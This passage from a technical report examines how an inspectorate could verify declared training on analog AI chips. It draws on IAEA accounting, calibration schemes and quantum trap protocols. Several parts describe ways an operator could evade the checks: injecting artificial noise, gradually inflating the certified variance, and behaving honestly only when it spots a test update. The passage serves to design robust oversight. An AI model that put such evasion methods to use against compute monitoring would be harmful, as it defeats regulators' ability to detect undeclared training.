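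An analog inspectorate could use the same idea to limit overstated noise. If most operators of a chip could measure its updates to within a certain error, an operator who reported much more noise would have to explain the difference or improve its equipment. The IAEA treats poor measurements as a problem in themselves, even if the accounts balance within the large uncertainty.

### Why large plants are harder to check

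The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* of plutonium as 8 kilograms, approximately the amount at which it can't exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This threshold is the same at every plant, but measurement error grows with the amount of material a plant handles.

For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA usually takes the uncertainty of the material balance to be about 1% of throughput. If the plant processes 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is 1 kilogram, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a loss of about 3.3 kilograms 95% of the time. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. Its standard deviation would be 80 kilograms and its detectable loss about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each.

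Closing the books more often helps only with some errors. For one month at the large plant, the standard deviation would be about 6.7 kilograms and the detectable loss about 22 kilograms. If the monthly errors were independent, the standard deviation for the year would be only 23 kilograms. But if every month had the same error from a badly calibrated instrument, it would still be 80 kilograms. The error from an analog device's unknown gain accumulates like this calibration error.

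A regulator worried about a fixed amount of undeclared training would need a more accurate noise model for a larger analog computer. For a given error in the certified noise variance, the share of undeclared training that can go undetected by the sum-of-squares test stays the same as the computer grows, so the amount that can be hidden grows.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Plutonium doesn't appear or disappear during chemical processing, apart from small and predictable losses to radioactive decay. The expected material balance is therefore zero however the plant works, and the IAEA mainly has to understand the errors of its instruments. No similar law fixes the sum of an analog tile's weights. The verifier has to use a model of the devices to predict how the weights change, and a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong or the claim was false.

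Inspectors can also take a sample of nuclear material to another laboratory and measure it again months later. A certifier could remove an analog chip, but its conductances would drift on the way and the operator would lose part of the computer. Reading the weights on site avoids both problems, but then the verifier relies on the operator's reading circuits.

The IAEA also has legal rights of access under agreements with the countries it inspects. Without a similar agreement, an inspectorate might not get enough access to analog chips to measure their noise. The IAEA supplements bookkeeping with seals and cameras, which make it harder to move material unnoticed. Similar measures could protect analog chips from tampering between audits.

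### Calibration during the check

The verifier could repeat some of the calibration during each audit instead of relying entirely on an old certificate. For example, it could choose *test updates*, for which it specifies the pulses and therefore knows what should happen.

Test updates on the working weights would disturb the training. If the verifier gave each device 31 upward pulses and then 31 downward ones, pulse-to-pulse variation would leave each weight about 0.0024 from where it started in the worked example's constant-step model, which is about three-quarters of an ordinary training update. This would happen even if upward and downward steps were equal on average.

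A *reference tile* would avoid this problem. It is an extra tile on the same chip that isn't used for training, so the verifier can send it any pulses. It has roughly the same temperature and supply voltage as the working tiles, and could receive similar numbers of pulses so that it wears at a similar rate. But measuring the reference tile can't determine the gains of individual devices elsewhere on the chip, and its average noise may differ from that of other tiles.

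The trainer must also be unable to alter the readings. Adding artificial noise a tenth as large as the real noise would raise the apparent variance by 1%, enough to hide an undeclared update as large as the declared one. The chip could sign the readings before the trainer's software receives them, but someone would then have to certify the signing circuit and its analog inputs.

The certifier could also keep *sealed sample chips*, picked at random when the manufacturer delivers a batch. If a dispute arises, the certifier or a second laboratory can measure them without asking the operator for access.

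Selecting chips at random matters more here than measuring each one many times. If 10% of the chips don't match the model, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% don't match, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Testing sample chips reveals little about wear, because they have been in storage while the others were training. The certifier could age some of them artificially, but would have to show that this had the same effect as real use.

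Updating the certificate from the trainer's own steps would also be risky. Suppose the rules let the certified variance rise by up to 0.1% a week if recent audits seem to support it. A trainer could add a little artificial noise each week, and after ten weeks the certified variance would be 1% higher. Recalibration rules should therefore limit the total change since the last independent measurement as well as the change between audits.

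### Learning the noise from quantum test rounds

A recent protocol for quantum computers gets calibration data from the same tests that check the computation. In *Noise Inference by Recycling Test Rounds in Verification Protocols*, Saha and Ollivier (2026) consider a client who sends work to a noisy quantum server that may be dishonest.

The client mixes computation rounds with test rounds in a random order. In a test round, it prepares some quantum bits, or qubits, as *traps*, whose measurement results it can predict. It encrypts all the qubits, so the server can't tell test rounds from computation rounds. If too many test rounds fail, the client rejects the whole job. Otherwise, it takes the most common answer from the computation rounds.

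After the job, the client gives the server the secrets behind the test rounds. An honest server can then work out which traps failed and use the failure rates to estimate the noise of its quantum gates. The server varies the order of the gates from round to round, which wouldn't change the result on a perfect machine but does change how errors spread. By comparing failure rates for different orders, the server can trace errors to individual gates.

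In a small simulated example, Saha and Ollivier removed one gate's influence from a trap by changing the order. The average trap result was 0.98674 with the gate's influence and 0.98938 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.99733, the noise parameter they had put into the simulation. They also simulated a 12 by 12 grid of qubits with error probabilities around 1%. The estimates showed no visible bias and became more precise as the number of samples rose from 10,000 to a million. They haven't yet tested the protocol on a real quantum computer.

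The server still has to assume what kind of noise it has. For example, it can't find which gate caused a pure phase error by changing the order, because such an error has the same effect in every order. In those cases, Saha and Ollivier suggest repeating a gate three times, which leaves the ideal result unchanged but increases the error.

The client learns much less than the server, only whether to accept or reject the job. Saha and Ollivier explain that a client who suspects the server of arbitrary cheating can't interpret the failures as ordinary noise. An honest server can, because it knows it isn't cheating. The protocol therefore helps the server stay calibrated but doesn't give the client a certified noise model.

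The client doesn't need a noise model for the security guarantee, but it must prepare and send encrypted qubits and keep the encryption details secret until the job is over. The computation must have a right answer that appears clearly more often than any other when the client repeats the computation. The noise must also be low enough for an honest server to pass most tests.

Analog training doesn't offer these conditions. The operator can see the data and pulses that reach its chip, so it may recognise a test update and behave honestly only then. The verifier could disguise tests as ordinary training examples, but these cause small changes that are hard to measure. Even an honest device responds randomly to a test pulse, whereas an ideal trap always gives the same result. An honest operator could still reuse the audit data to update its own noise model, as the quantum server does.

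### Standards and public data

An analog scheme could copy the procedure in the random number standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 20543 (ISO/IEC, 2019) divides the work much as the NIST and BSI schemes do. The vendor can submit precise security claims, which an evaluator can test, certify or reject. The vendor also needs a stochastic model, supported by technical arguments from the design of the device. But under any of these standards, an evaluator would certify an analog chip only as a source of random numbers, and the certificate wouldn't cover how far a training pulse should move a weight.

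JEDEC, a semiconductor standards body, also has tests for ordinary memory chips, but they measure how many times a memory can be rewritten and how long it keeps its data. A digital memory passes as long as the circuits can still read the stored bits correctly. An analog device could keep its value for years and still respond 5% less to each pulse than when new, which would be enough to invalidate its certificate for training.

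AIHWKit's presets are the most convenient public data for a first attempt. Anyone can inspect their parameters and run the same model, which would help two parties reproduce each other's calculations. But IBM publishes them as simulation settings, so they lack the chip-specific uncertainties, wear limits and expiry dates that a certificate needs. It is unclear whether any standards body had begun to certify analog update models by 2026.

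A public reference dataset could be useful even before anyone issues certificates. It would need measurements of repeated small pulses on devices from many chips and several production batches, with the temperature, timing and number of earlier pulses recorded for each measurement. Several laboratories could also measure the same sample chips and compare their results. If they disagreed about the noise variance by 2%, nobody could certify it to within 0.3%, however many devices each laboratory had measured.
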